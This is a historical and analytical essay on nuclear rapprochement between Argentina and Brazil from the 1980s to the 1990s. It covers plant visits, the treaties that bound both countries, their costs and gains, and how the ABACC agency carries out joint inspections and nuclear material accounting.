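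In November 1983, President Reynaldo Bignone of Argentina wrote to President Figueiredo of Brazil to give him advance notice of Argentina's uranium enrichment, before telling the United States. The Argentine foreign minister informed other Latin American governments at a private meeting with their ambassadors. Figueiredo replied with congratulations. The newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* soon obtained the letter and reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a bomb.

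The notice was mainly a courtesy, since Argentina was about to make the news public. It had kept Pilcaniyeu secret for five years, even from Ornstein, because it feared that American pressure would end the project before it worked. By November 1983 the first enrichment test had succeeded and that danger had passed. But Brazil heard the news from Argentina's president, and before Washington did, which Brazilian officials took as a sign that Argentina was treating the relationship with special care.

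Brazil's reassurance about the plant itself came from its embassy in Buenos Aires. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, who was then working on nuclear affairs at Brazil's National Security Council, recalled that the announcement surprised Brazil, which had expected Argentina to concentrate on reprocessing. An embassy diplomat then studied the electricity supply around Pilcaniyeu and concluded that there was too little power to run the large compressors needed for gaseous diffusion on any significant scale. Brazil still stepped up its own enrichment work. Castro Neves's calm account fits the embassy's analysis but leaves out this competitive response, which Mallea and colleagues describe.

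### Who offered to give up peaceful explosions

Since the 1960s both countries had insisted on their right to peaceful nuclear explosions, so renouncing it would have been a real concession. Sources differ on who first proposed doing so. Spektor writes that Argentina sought a joint renunciation in the early 1980s and that Brazil refused for the next ten years. The Wilson Center says Brazil made the first proposal.

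The documents support the Wilson Center's account. In December 1983, a few days before Alfonsín took office, Brazil's foreign minister, Ramiro Saraiva Guerreiro, raised the idea of a joint declaration with his incoming Argentine counterpart, Dante Caputo. The following May, one of Guerreiro's advisers, Roberto Abdenur, proposed it to Jorge Sábato, who handled nuclear negotiations at the Argentine foreign ministry. Argentina accepted, but Brazil then withdrew the offer because the rest of its government would not support it. A secret Brazilian paper of April 1985 describes the declaration as the foreign ministry's own suggestion and records that the country's nuclear agencies had still not agreed to it.

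Argentina revived the proposal in May 1985, and from then on Brazil was the one refusing it. Spektor may be referring to this refusal, though it lasted about five years, not ten.

Abdenur had made clear that he was speaking personally, so Brazil risked almost nothing. Castro Neves called the approach a trial balloon, which the foreign ministry hoped would commit the rest of the government before it could object. Argentina's announcement about Pilcaniyeu had probably prompted the approach. Adolfo Saracho, the first head of the Argentine foreign ministry's nuclear and disarmament department, remembered the offer as a pleasant surprise. He knew about the divisions in Brasília, so he was not very puzzled when the offer disappeared. Brazil still learned from the attempt that Argentina would give up the right to nuclear explosions if Brazil did too, and the Argentines saw that Brazil's diplomats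 could not speak for its armed forces.

### Foz do Iguaçu

Alfonsín first had to find out whether his own country's nuclear programme was peaceful. Some in his party suspected that the generals had been working on a bomb, so a small group that included Caputo and Sábato spent about three months interviewing researchers and reading documents at the atomic energy commission. The group found only peaceful work.

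In February 1985 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, suggested a regional safeguards system to Tancredo Neves, Brazil's civilian president-elect. By March Alfonsín was talking about safeguards between the two countries alone. Neves died before taking office, and his running mate, José Sarney, became president. In May Alfonsín's foreign minister, Dante Caputo, put the proposal to his new Brazilian counterpart, Olavo Setúbal. An Argentine memorandum for the meeting gave three aims: to assure each side that the other was not about to make explosives, to protect industrial secrets, and to help the two nuclear industries develop together. Setúbal said that the subject was sensitive and that he would have to consult others.

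Brazil's navy, air force and nuclear commission could not agree on inspections. According to Castro Neves, the navy was happy to have inspectors at the air force's programme and the air force was happy to have them at the commission's, but none of the three wanted them at its own. Some Brazilian diplomats also suspected that Argentina wanted the agreement mainly to make its programme respectable and get back into the international nuclear market. When Ornstein was shown a Brazilian paper on the subject in 2012, he thought it very perceptive. He said Argentina did want to look more open without accepting full-scope IAEA safeguards, and that an agreement with Brazil was the only way to do it.

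Two incidents caused friction in the months before the two presidents met. In September a newspaper quoted Brazil's army minister, General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, as favouring the building of nuclear weapons. The Argentine ambassador asked for a meeting with Setúbal, and several Brazilian ministers and officials denied any such plan. Sarney told Argentina in advance that he would assure the United Nations General Assembly that Brazil's programme was entirely peaceful. The Brazilian flights over Pilcaniyeu followed in October. Saracho said that the flights caused concern and that his government asked Brazil to explain them. He also said that Alfonsín knew about both incidents and decided not to raise them with Sarney.

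The Brazilian witnesses openly disagreed on only a few points, and one was how seriously to take General Leônidas. Two said that he had never really opposed closer ties with Argentina and had talked up the danger to get money for the army. Sebastião do Rego Barros, another former diplomat, then described a briefing that the general had arranged for the foreign minister, Setúbal, in the first year of civilian rule. Officers told Setúbal that in a war with Argentina, Brazil's ammunition would last five hours and the army would have to retreat as far north as Curitiba. Setúbal, a banker by profession, came out astonished. The briefing may also have been a bid for money, but it gives no sign that the army had stopped thinking of Argentina as an enemy.

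Alfonsín and Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, in November 1985. During the trip, Alfonsín visited the Itaipu dam, the cause of the old river dispute. Argentines remember that Alfonsín offered to go as soon as he landed, but Sarney always said he had suggested it himself. By going, the Argentine president publicly accepted that his country had lost the argument over the dam.

On nuclear matters Alfonsín got much less than he wanted. Argentina proposed including "bilateral safeguards" in the joint declaration, but the Brazilian delegation had instructions to oppose mutual inspections and offered a working group instead. The declaration committed both countries to nuclear activity for peaceful purposes only, but neither could check the other's compliance. The two foreign ministries ran the working group with help from nuclear specialists, and it met about every four months. Progress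 was slow, but the same people kept meeting and visiting each other's laboratories. After a radiation accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in September 1987, Argentina immediately sent specialists under an accident agreement signed the year before.

Spektor calls Argentina's approach "strategic patience". Argentina kept asking for more openness but accepted that Brazil would move slowly, knowing that President Sarney, who had not been elected to the office, depended on the army's support. Spektor argues that Argentina could wait because it was not very worried about Brazil's intentions.

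### The shafts at Cachimbo

In August 1986, *Folha de São Paulo* revealed the Brazilian air force's suspected nuclear test shafts at Cachimbo. The Argentine foreign ministry asked the Brazilian embassy for an explanation. Brazil replied with a "non-paper", an unsigned note that a government could disown. The note said that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste and that Brazil had kept them secret because environmental groups would object.

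Argentina asked for nothing more. Saracho explained that relations were very good at the time. Ornstein admitted that the shafts caused "some bewilderment" and that he and his colleagues doubted the waste story, since they would not have chosen such a site for waste. They thought somebody in the armed forces might have taken an early step towards a test, but saw no sign that a test was near. Spektor writes that Argentina had known of the site and that Brazil never officially informed it. The two accounts are compatible, because an unsigned note containing a cover story hardly counts as official information.

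The witnesses may have understated the alarm. At a 1996 workshop in Israel, attended by some of the people involved and by foreign experts, nobody disputed that Cachimbo had seriously worried officials and scientists in both countries. But the Argentine government's behaviour supports the witnesses' calmer account. It judged that a public row would do more harm than good, and within a year it was showing Sarney its own most sensitive plant. It would have had little reason to be so relaxed if it had expected a Brazilian bomb soon.

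The Brazilian air force minister, General Délio Jardim de Mattos, sent Figueiredo a paper proposing a nuclear explosion on 14 March 1985, the last day of military government, to crown the regime's achievements. He suggested using a small container of highly enriched uranium bought from China, but acknowledged in the paper that Brazil lacked the technical means. Castro Neves, who had to write the assessment, advised that the idea was madness, and Figueiredo dropped it. Castro Neves visited Cachimbo in 1984 and 1985 and saw no equipment for a test, only holes that filled with water.

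He said that Sarney received a full report on the nuclear programme, including Cachimbo, soon after becoming president. If so, Sarney already knew about the shafts when he signed the declaration at Foz do Iguaçu. In 2005 Sarney told an interviewer that he had ordered the site closed and that the military had disobeyed him. Castro Neves thought Sarney was embellishing his own role. In either account, even a sincere promise from Sarney did not guarantee what the air force would do.

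On 18 September 1990 President Fernando Collor, the first Brazilian president in three decades to win a direct election, went to Cachimbo and sealed a shaft in front of the press. This showed, as declarations could not, that a civilian president could now publicly overrule the armed forces on a nuclear matter. The closure had little practical effect, since the air force could have drilled another shaft and had never had a nuclear device to put in one. Soon afterwards Collor told the United Nations that Brazil renounced peaceful nuclear explosions, a step its own diplomats had first suggested almost seven years earlier.

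### Presidents at the plants

Argentina's boldest gesture came in July 1987, when Alfonsín took Sarney to the Pilcaniyeu plant. No safeguards applied to the plant, and Argentina had never opened it to the public. About a hundred people came with Sarney, and technicians answered their questions. Saracho said that Argentina had considered whether Brazil would return the invitation but did not make that a condition. Alfonsín was also urging the superpowers to disarm, together with the leaders of India, Mexico, Tanzania, Sweden and Greece, and he wanted Argentina to set an example.

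Officials in Brasília saw immediately that if Sarney accepted the invitation to Pilcaniyeu, Brazil would have to open Aramar, the navy's centrifuge plant at Iperó, which was also outside safeguards. Rex Nazaré, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, warned that each visit would create pressure for more openness. Castro Neves thought Nazaré was mainly protecting his own position in the programme. The navy's leaders did not object, though some of its engineers disliked the idea of Argentines looking at their work.

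Brazil first returned the courtesy Argentina had shown it in 1983. At the beginning of September 1987, Sarney sent Ricupero, by then his special adviser, to Buenos Aires in an air force plane with a letter for Alfonsín. Sarney wrote that Brazil had learned to enrich uranium and would shortly announce it. He chose someone from his own office instead of a foreign ministry diplomat to make the message personal. Alfonsín read the letter at his official residence, thanked Ricupero and chatted with him about Argentina's elections. Sábato later called the Brazilian programme "absolutely legitimate".

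Ricupero thought the announcement made agreement easier because Brazil no longer felt behind. He said it had been very difficult to persuade the reluctant parts of the Brazilian government while they believed Argentina was ahead. Ornstein agreed that Brazil found it easier to negotiate as an equal. On this account, a technical advance by one rival helped both to stop, the opposite of what one would expect in an arms race. This effect depended on the advance closing a gap, and might have been very different if Brazil had already been ahead.

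Alfonsín visited Aramar in April 1988. He and Sarney turned the working group into a permanent committee that was to meet every 120 days, alternating between the two countries. In November Sarney toured the reprocessing plant at Ezeiza. The two presidents also announced a joint project on fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume, but neither government found the money for it.

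Ezeiza was the easiest of the three plants to show. Work on it had stalled, and it lacked the equipment to cut up spent fuel and dispose of the waste. Ornstein said the plant could not operate without that equipment. Opening the two enrichment plants exposed more, because both held designs that the countries regarded as commercial secrets.

### What the visitors learned

A specialist can learn a lot from a short visit to a plant without measuring anything, because the size of the building, the number of machines and the power supply all limit how much the plant can produce. Asking the operators questions also helps. In 1974 Castro Neves, then a junior diplomat in Buenos Aires, accompanied a Brazilian delegation to Argentina's Atucha I reactor with a list of questions from Brazil's nuclear specialists. He asked how long the fuel stayed in the reactor and how often the operators replaced it.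 Fuel that is removed early contains plutonium better suited to bombs. After five or six questions, the director told him not to worry, because Argentina was not building a bomb.

The invitations were also some evidence that neither government was hiding a weapons programme. Any host gives away technical secrets and may reveal that its plant is less impressive than it announced, but a government hiding a weapons programme would have more to lose by letting foreign engineers in. Such an invitation is the kind of costly signal that Kydd describes. The signal was stronger at Pilcaniyeu and Aramar than at Foz do Iguaçu, where the two presidents only signed a text.

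The visits still provided limited evidence, because the hosts decided what to show. Ornstein said that technical visitors generally had access to every part of a plant but did not see the details of how things were made. The presidents and many of their companions could not follow the technical explanations. Visitors had no right to measure how much uranium entered and left a plant, or to return without an invitation. In the earlier model, the visits could lower a government's estimate of q, the chance that its rival was cheating undetected, but they did little to raise d, the chance of catching a cheat in time.

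Both countries had shown that a host could easily mislead a visitor. Before the 1983 announcement, American satellite photographs had raised suspicions about Pilcaniyeu, and the nuclear attaché at the US embassy asked to see the site. Ornstein said that the Argentines camouflaged everything and gave the attaché a false tour. When Richard Kennedy, the chief American nuclear negotiator, heard about Brazil's centrifuges and asked to see them, the Brazilians showed him two old German machines, taken as reparations after the Second World War, that had never enriched anything. Castro Neves overheard Kennedy tell an assistant that Brazil would need decades to get anywhere.

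Visits to declared plants could not have revealed the shafts at Cachimbo, which a newspaper exposed. Visitors could also get the wrong idea from the plants they did see. Argentina's specialists believed at the time that they were somewhat ahead of Brazil, but Ornstein said in 2012 that he was only then learning that Brazil had been ahead.

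## What each country gave up, kept and gained

Argentina and Brazil signed five joint declarations on nuclear policy between 1985 and 1988, but none ruled out peaceful nuclear explosions. The two governments ruled out such explosions in stages between 1990 and 1998, first in a joint statement, then in a treaty between themselves, and finally in treaties with other countries.

### The promises, text by text

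Presidents Fernando Collor of Brazil and Carlos Menem of Argentina, who had succeeded Alfonsín in 1989, signed a declaration on common nuclear policy at Foz do Iguaçu on 28 November 1990. They approved a shared set of accounting rules, the Common System, for all nuclear activities in both countries. Within 45 days each side was to give the other a list of its nuclear facilities and an inventory of its nuclear material, and inspectors were to make their first visits to each other's central records. The two governments would also negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA. *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina* (Burns, 1990), a memorandum to members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes the Spanish text and an English translation.

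The presidents' decisions did not ban nuclear explosives. The preamble refers only to using nuclear energy exclusively for peaceful purposes, much as the earlier declarations had. Collor had renounced peaceful nuclear explosions in a speech at the United Nations two months before, but a later president could have ignored that speech.

The English and Spanish versions of the text differ on when the governments would work to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the regional ban on nuclear weapons, fully into force. In the English translation, they would do so "pending" an agreement with the IAEA, which suggests that they would start at once. The Spanish phrase is *una vez concluido*, "once concluded", so in that version the ban had to wait until the two countries had settled the terms of inspection.

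Argentina and Brazil made their promise binding on 18 July 1991, when they signed an agreement at Guadalajara, Mexico. According to NTI, an American non-profit that tracks arms control treaties, their main commitments were to use nuclear material and facilities only for peaceful purposes, and not to test, make or acquire nuclear weapons or let anyone else station them on their territory.

Article 1 extended the ban to every kind of nuclear explosive. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history of the inspection proposals, quotes the reason given, that "at present no technical distinction can be made" between peaceful and military devices. The ban on peaceful explosions therefore lasts only as long as nobody can tell the two apart. This condition has little practical effect, but it probably helped the diplomats, because neither government had to admit it had been wrong to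 claim a right to peaceful explosions.

By accepting the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, Brazil gave up something its military rulers had formally approved. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra, 2018) describes a secret paper of November 1984 by General Danilo Venturini, secretary of the National Security Council. It listed the production of nuclear explosives among the aims of the parallel programme, and the president had approved it. Venturini told *Folha de São Paulo* in 1995 that the explosives were for engineering work such as opening a channel. Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra cite no comparable Argentine document and found no evidence that either country had an actual weapons programme. All three were close to these events, José Goldemberg as Collor's science secretary and the other two through their work at ABACC.

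In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which came into force in March 1994 after Brazil's Congress ratified it. The Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) reproduces the text. Under Article 1, both countries accept safeguards on "all nuclear material in all nuclear activities", the full-scope safeguards that both had long refused.

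Argentina and Brazil then turned to the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Besides the dispute over peaceful explosions, both governments had disliked a rule that let other members request special inspections, which they thought could start quarrels. Argentina, Brazil and Chile proposed amendments that put such inspections in the hands of the IAEA alone. The amended treaty took effect for Argentina in January 1994 and for Brazil in May. Brazil also gave up its condition that the treaty would bind it only when everyone else had joined. In return, both countries came under a protocol in which the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members. Argentina, which had fought one of those powers, Britain, in 1982, could not have got that assurance from Brazil.

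Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998. By then the treaty added few restrictions, since both countries had already banned nuclear explosives and accepted full-scope safeguards. Goldemberg and his co-authors point out that the NPT is looser than the Guadalajara agreement in one respect, because it does not clearly forbid a non-nuclear country to host another country's weapons. By joining, the two governments mainly gave up a diplomatic position, since both had spent decades calling the treaty discriminatory. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* presents ABACC as a way for the two countries to become credible partners in non-proliferation without joining the NPT. That was true in 1991, but Argentina joined less than four years later.

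### If one country leaves

The agreements differ in what one country's departure would mean for the other.

| Agreement | Binding from | If one country leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Guadalajara agreement | December 1991 | It ends for both |
| Quadripartite Agreement | March 1994 | It ends for both, because it lasts only while both are in the Guadalajara agreement |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | January 1994 (Argentina), May 1994 (Brazil) | The other stays bound unless it withdraws too |
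| NPT | February 1995 (Argentina), September 1998 (Brazil) | The other stays bound unless it withdraws too |

The Guadalajara agreement has only two members, so it ends if either leaves. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach by one would also entitle the other to suspend or end it. Article 26 of the Quadripartite Agreement keeps that agreement in force only while both countries belong to the Guadalajara one. If Argentina left, IAEA inspectors would therefore lose their rights under the Quadripartite Agreement in Brazil as well. The older, narrower safeguards agreements would presumably revive, because Article 23 only suspends them, but they did not cover the two enrichment plants, Pilcaniyeu and Aramar.

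The Guadalajara agreement made each country's restraint legally conditional on the other's. From December 1991 until Tlatelolco took effect in 1994, it was the only treaty in force that forbade either country to build a bomb, and either government could have released both by leaving. Since then, each has also been bound by treaty to other countries. If Argentina left the Guadalajara agreement today, Brazil would still have to forgo weapons and would need to negotiate a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Brazil's 1988 constitution also allows nuclear activities only for peaceful purposes and with the approval of Congress, whatever Argentina does.

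Each country's restraint still depends on the other's, though less directly. A member can leave either the NPT or Tlatelolco on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger. If either country built a bomb, the other would almost certainly have grounds to leave. It would have to announce and justify its departure, whereas under the Guadalajara agreement alone it would have been free without taking those steps.

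Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995, three and a half years before Brazil. This is weak evidence that Argentina was willing to renounce nuclear weapons alone. Brazil had already accepted the Guadalajara ban, the Tlatelolco ban and full-scope safeguards, so Argentina took very little risk by going first.

The agreement covers a country's breach of its obligations to the IAEA more fully than a dispute between Argentina and Brazil. If the IAEA's board cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, it may report the matter under the agency's statute. NTI describes referral to the UN Security Council as automatic, but under Article 15 the board decides. Other disputes can go to five arbitrators. Argentina, Brazil and ABACC jointly choose two, the IAEA chooses two, and those four choose the chairman. Because the procedure treats Argentina and Brazil as one side, it is hard to see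 how it would settle a dispute between them.

### What both countries kept

None of these agreements forbids enrichment or reprocessing. The preamble to the Quadripartite Agreement preserves each country's "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article 4 requires inspectors to avoid hampering economic and technological development. Argentina kept its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and Brazil kept its own at Aramar. Both still ran power and research reactors, and Argentina continued to sell research reactors abroad, including one to Australia.

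Two decades after the Guadalajara agreement, Brazil had a broader nuclear industry than before. It was mining and milling uranium, making reactor fuel, operating two power stations and building a third, according to a Portuguese-language study from the Carnegie Endowment. World Nuclear News' *Brazil, Argentina extend cooperation* reports that Argentina also had two power reactors running at about that time, and that the two governments planned to develop a research reactor together.

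Both countries kept the skills and machines that a bomb programme would start from, but they lacked the material. Goldemberg and colleagues list both as holding no weapons-usable stock, meaning a kilogram or more of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. A government that broke its promise would first have to enrich uranium further or start separating plutonium, and inspectors would have some chance of noticing.

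The most unusual thing the two countries kept was the right to nuclear-powered submarines. In 1982 both navies had seen what such submarines could do, when a British one sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*. The ban covers nuclear explosives, so it does not apply to submarine reactors, even though they are a military use of nuclear energy. The reactors still create a problem for inspectors, because the fuel may be highly enriched and a navy will not let foreigners aboard to check it.

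Under Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement, a country that wants to use nuclear material to power a vessel must tell the IAEA through ABACC and make clear that it will not use the material for explosives while special procedures apply. It then agrees on those procedures with the IAEA. They apply only while the material is powering the vessel, and ordinary safeguards resume as soon as the material goes anywhere else. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the fuel, but has no right to approve the project or learn its secret details.

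The standard safeguards agreement for NPT members lets a country remove submarine fuel from safeguards altogether. Goldemberg and colleagues argue that Article 13 is stricter because some form of control continues throughout. They are right about the wording, but how strict the article is in practice depends on procedures that it leaves for later negotiation.

Both countries have the right to use nuclear reactors to power submarines, but it has been worth much more to Brazil. When the two governments discussed a joint uranium company in the 2000s, newspapers suggested that they might also develop a submarine reactor together. The governments soon dropped the idea, the Carnegie Endowment (2009) reports, and Brazil made clear that the reactor project belonged to its navy alone.

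### What stopped

In May 1990 Collor set up a group to review Brazil's nuclear work. It reported that the country had abandoned almost all of its projects except the navy's enrichment programme. The air force's laser enrichment had not got beyond the laboratory, and the army's graphite reactor was too expensive to be practical. Collor ended the secret military programme but let the navy, which had made the most progress, continue its submarine project under civilian oversight and safeguards.

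Carlos Feu Alvim, ABACC's first Brazilian secretary, and Leonam dos Santos Guimarães described both sides' losses in Nuclear Engineering International in 2012. Argentina halted the reprocessing plant at Ezeiza in 1990, after years of technical and financial trouble. It also ended the Condor ballistic missile project, which had worried foreign governments although it was not part of the nuclear programme. In Brazil, the army's reactor project stopped, but President Fernando Henrique Cardoso revived it in 1997, when full-scope safeguards were already in force. It was later suspended again.

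The largest single loss on paper was Ezeiza, a half-finished building that Argentina gave up. Both countries also lost the freedom to work in secret, to stockpile plutonium and to bargain over what they might do with it. Hedging was meant to preserve that freedom, which is much harder to value than a building. In the 1970s, President Geisel told Brazil's National Security Council that the government did not intend to make weapons but should keep the option open.

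### What it cost and what it saved

In the earlier model, what each country lost by renouncing nuclear weapons depends partly on whether its programmes were worth more than they cost. The best-known figure for Brazil is the planned cost of its German reactors, which Goldemberg and colleagues put at $10 billion, a higher starting figure than the 1985 US estimate implies. This figure is a poor guide to Brazil's loss because the reactors were civilian and under safeguards. No promise about weapons required Brazil to give them up, and it had already dropped most of them because of the expense.

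Neither Goldemberg and colleagues nor Feu Alvim and Guimarães give a total cost for the secret programmes. There is better evidence that money was short. Brazil's programme lacked resources after the country spent heavily on its agreement with Germany, and in 1982 Brazilian intelligence agents in Buenos Aires noted that Argentina had financial difficulties too. By 1990 both countries had large foreign debts, and prices in each rose more than tenfold that year. A plant that had been funded for a decade and had produced little was an obvious thing to cut, with or without an agreement.

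Export controls also hurt Brazil. The United States put it on a list of countries suspected of secret weapons work, and the US Department of Commerce blocked deliveries of high-speed computers to buyers including the state oil company Petrobras, the national space research institute and universities, none of which had anything to do with a bomb. The parallel programme was therefore costing Brazil more than its own budget, though Goldemberg and colleagues describe the damage without estimating it in dollars.

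The inspections were cheap by comparison. ABACC's 2010 budget was $4 million. NTI puts the cost of ABACC's first 1,200 or so inspections at around $20 million, with the two countries lending the inspectors.

The gains are harder to measure. Suppliers became less suspicious, and in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepted the Quadripartite Agreement as one way to qualify for sensitive enrichment and reprocessing technology. The two countries also gained weight in negotiations. The Brazilian government recalled in 2016 that the talks with the IAEA were the first in which they had faced an international body as a single delegation. *Keeping the Lid on Nuclear Arms*, an early assessment by the Wisconsin Project, argued that the agreement showed countries outside the NPT could move towards international safeguards without sacrificing national pride or autonomy. Keeping both mattered a good deal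 to governments whose officers and diplomats had refused the NPT on principle.

Argentina and Brazil restructured their bank debts under an American-backed scheme in 1993 and 1994, but the nuclear agreements are not needed to explain those deals. Mexico, which had no bomb option to give up, had been the first country to get one. People often assume that better standing with creditors was part of the nuclear bargain, since both presidents were trying to win back foreign lenders. Costa's dissertation on the two countries' nuclear diplomacy describes the 1990s as a period of building credibility and integrating trade, marked by accession to the NPT. Silva and Mallmann (2019) put more weight on American pressure and on US dominance after the Cold War. Neither argument establishes that a lender offered better terms because of a nuclear promise.

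Civilian control of the armed forces was probably a more important gain for the presidents, especially in Brazil. The agreements gave Collor a reason to open military laboratories to outside inspectors, which no Brazilian government had done before. A later president who wanted to restart secret work would have to hide it from Argentine engineers as well as from Congress. This was a loss for the army and air force, and by 1991 the services that lost the most had the least say. How much was given up through renunciation therefore depends on whose losses one counts.

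### Trade and Mercosur

The largest benefit claimed for the nuclear agreement is trade. Goldemberg and colleagues write that trade between Argentina and Brazil increased sevenfold in the five years after the agreement. By 2010 trade was 15 times the 1990 level, or ten times after adjusting for inflation. Feu Alvim and Guimarães go further and attribute a tenfold increase in economic cooperation to the agreements, starting with ABACC.

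The obvious rival explanation is Mercosur, the trade bloc that Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay founded by treaty in March 1991. Goldemberg and colleagues reply that the negotiators treated the nuclear agreement as a precondition for Mercosur. This is difficult to accept literally, because the governments signed the Mercosur treaty four months before the Guadalajara agreement. The declaration of November 1990 could have been that precondition, but economic integration was already under way by then. ABACC's list of agreements includes an integration act of 1986 and an integration treaty of 1988, and the first reason the presidents gave for the 1990 declaration was their decision to strengthen that process.

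Other changes would have increased trade even if both countries had kept their nuclear secrets. Mercosur cut tariffs, and Argentina and Brazil brought hyperinflation under control in 1991 and 1994 respectively, which made it much easier for firms to agree on prices across the border. Trade fell between 2007 and 2009 and again in the years before 2018, and Goldemberg and colleagues attribute both declines to economic trouble. ABACC kept inspecting through both declines, so trade seems to have followed the two economies rather than nuclear trust.

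Goldemberg and colleagues compare trade between Argentina and Brazil with trade between India and Pakistan, which is only a sixth as large. That comparison cannot separate cause from effect, since hostile governments also block trade. A fairer test would compare Brazil's trade with Argentina to its trade with Uruguay and Paraguay, which joined the same bloc without any nuclear rivalry to settle. If trade with all three grew at a similar rate, the nuclear agreement would explain little of the growth.

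A nuclear quarrel would probably have made Mercosur harder to negotiate, and the agreements seem to have removed that risk. No figure for that benefit would be credible, but the two countries gave up little even without counting it. Most of the work they stopped was failing or unaffordable, they kept most of what they valued, and the inspections cost a few million dollars a year. On balance, both governments probably lost almost nothing and may have gained. However, either country could have had much of the saving by itself. It could have cancelled a bad project without its neighbour's agreement, and since 1978 American law had made nuclear exports depend on the buyer's own safeguards, regardless of what its neighbour did.

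## How the joint inspections work

Argentina could cancel its own nuclear projects, but it could not find out on its own what the Brazilian navy was doing with its uranium. In the 1980s, each government saw the other's nuclear plants only when the host offered a tour. Since 1992, ABACC has inspected the plants under fixed rules, with the right to measure the nuclear material there and return for further inspections.

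### The inspectors and their rules

ABACC applies the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (SCCC), the shared rules the two presidents approved in 1990. Feu Alvim and Guimarães, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, divide the rules into three parts: what a plant must do to get a licence, what each country's nuclear regulator must do, and what the two countries do jointly. A manual lists the procedures for checking each plant.

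ABACC is small. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a governing commission of four people, two from each country, and a secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians, with eleven administrative staff. The two most senior officers, one from each country, alternate as secretary and deputy every year. Most technical jobs are also paired, so an Argentine and a Brazilian share responsibility for planning, for accounting and for running the inspections.

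ABACC draws its inspectors from a list rather than from its permanent staff. In 2024 the list had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines, most of whom spent the year in their ordinary jobs in the two countries' nuclear industries. ABACC called up 55 of them for missions, sending Argentines to Brazilian plants and Brazilians to Argentine ones. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an Argentine who has twice run ABACC's planning, told Dunlap that these inspectors know the technology they are looking at, whereas IAEA inspectors may not know it in detail. ABACC's inspectors still need training in the other country's arrangements. In August 2025 ABACC taught twelve Brazilians about the cameras and other surveillance systems in Argentine plants.

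### One inspection from start to finish

Preparation for the yearly stocktaking at a Brazilian reactor-fuel factory begins before the factory has any uranium in it. The operator fills in a questionnaire about the building's layout, its capacity and the route material will take through it. ABACC and the IAEA each examine the answers. They divide the factory into "material balance areas", zones small enough for inspectors to measure everything that enters, leaves or stays inside, and choose where to take the measurements. Inspectors also visit to check that the building matches its description. ABACC made 61 such visits in 2024.

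Once the factory is running, the operator records the weight and enrichment of every batch that arrives or leaves, and these records go to the national authority. In Argentina that is the Nuclear Regulatory Authority. In Brazil it was for many years the national nuclear commission, and by November 2026 a newer National Nuclear Safety Authority was attending the joint meetings. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* explains that all states under safeguards of this kind must keep a national accounting system. Argentina and Brazil also have ABACC, which collects both countries' reports, checks the figures and keeps central accounts. Under the Quadripartite Agreement, which the Centre for International Law reproduces, ABACC must tell the IAEA about any change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month.

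For the stocktaking, the operator measures everything in the factory and lists it batch by batch. ABACC calls in Argentine inspectors and arranges for an IAEA team to come at the same time. The IAEA normally gives a week's notice at a factory like this one, and at least 24 hours at plants that process plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. It can also make some routine inspections without notice.

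The inspectors start by auditing the operator's records against the reports that ABACC received. Next they check the operator's list against the containers in the building and pick some at random for testing. They weigh containers and use radiation detectors to measure the uranium's enrichment without opening anything. They take small samples from a few containers for chemical analysis. They also examine the seals, review the camera recordings and wipe surfaces for dust, since even a few particles of highly enriched uranium would need explaining in a plant that should have none. In 2024, ABACC made 1,581 measurements with portable equipment and collected 49 samples of nuclear material and 56 of dust.

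ABACC cannot afford its own laboratories, so it uses existing ones in the two countries. Dunlap notes that samples from one country may go to the other for analysis. ABACC then uses the results to check whether the factory's stock matches its accounts, and reports the same findings to both governments and the IAEA. This reduces the risk that either government misreads the other. At the end of each year, the secretariat draws a conclusion about each country. For 2024, it found no evidence that either had broken its commitments.

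### Material accounting

The central calculation is a simple one:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount that should be in the plant, and the closing stock is the amount measured there. The difference is almost never exactly zero, because scales and detectors are imperfect and some uranium sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the difference, and whether that error is large enough to hide the theft of a significant amount.

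The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. For less enriched uranium it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich the uranium further and would lose some of it in the process.

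Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factory starts the year with 400 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched fuel material. It receives 1,000 kilograms, ships 980 and has 415 at the end of the year.

400 + 1,000 − 980 − 415 = 5 kilograms unaccounted for

If each of the four figures has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 0.3 per cent, the errors are 1.2, 3.0, 2.9 and 1.2 kilograms. If the errors are also independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 4.5 kilograms. Measurement error alone would then produce a gap of 5 kilograms or more, in either direction, about a quarter of the time, so this result is no cause for alarm. If the inspectors investigate any shortfall of more than twice the combined error, or about 9 kilograms, they are practically certain to notice 75 missing kilograms.

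The method works less well as a plant gets bigger. If every quantity in the example were ten times larger, the combined error would be 45 kilograms and the threshold for an investigation about 91. A theft of 75 kilograms would then cross the threshold only about 36 per cent of the time. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would get more false alarms. Drawing up the balance more often helps, because less material passes through the plant between counts. Seals and cameras also help, because they can show that nobody has touched a container since the last measurement.

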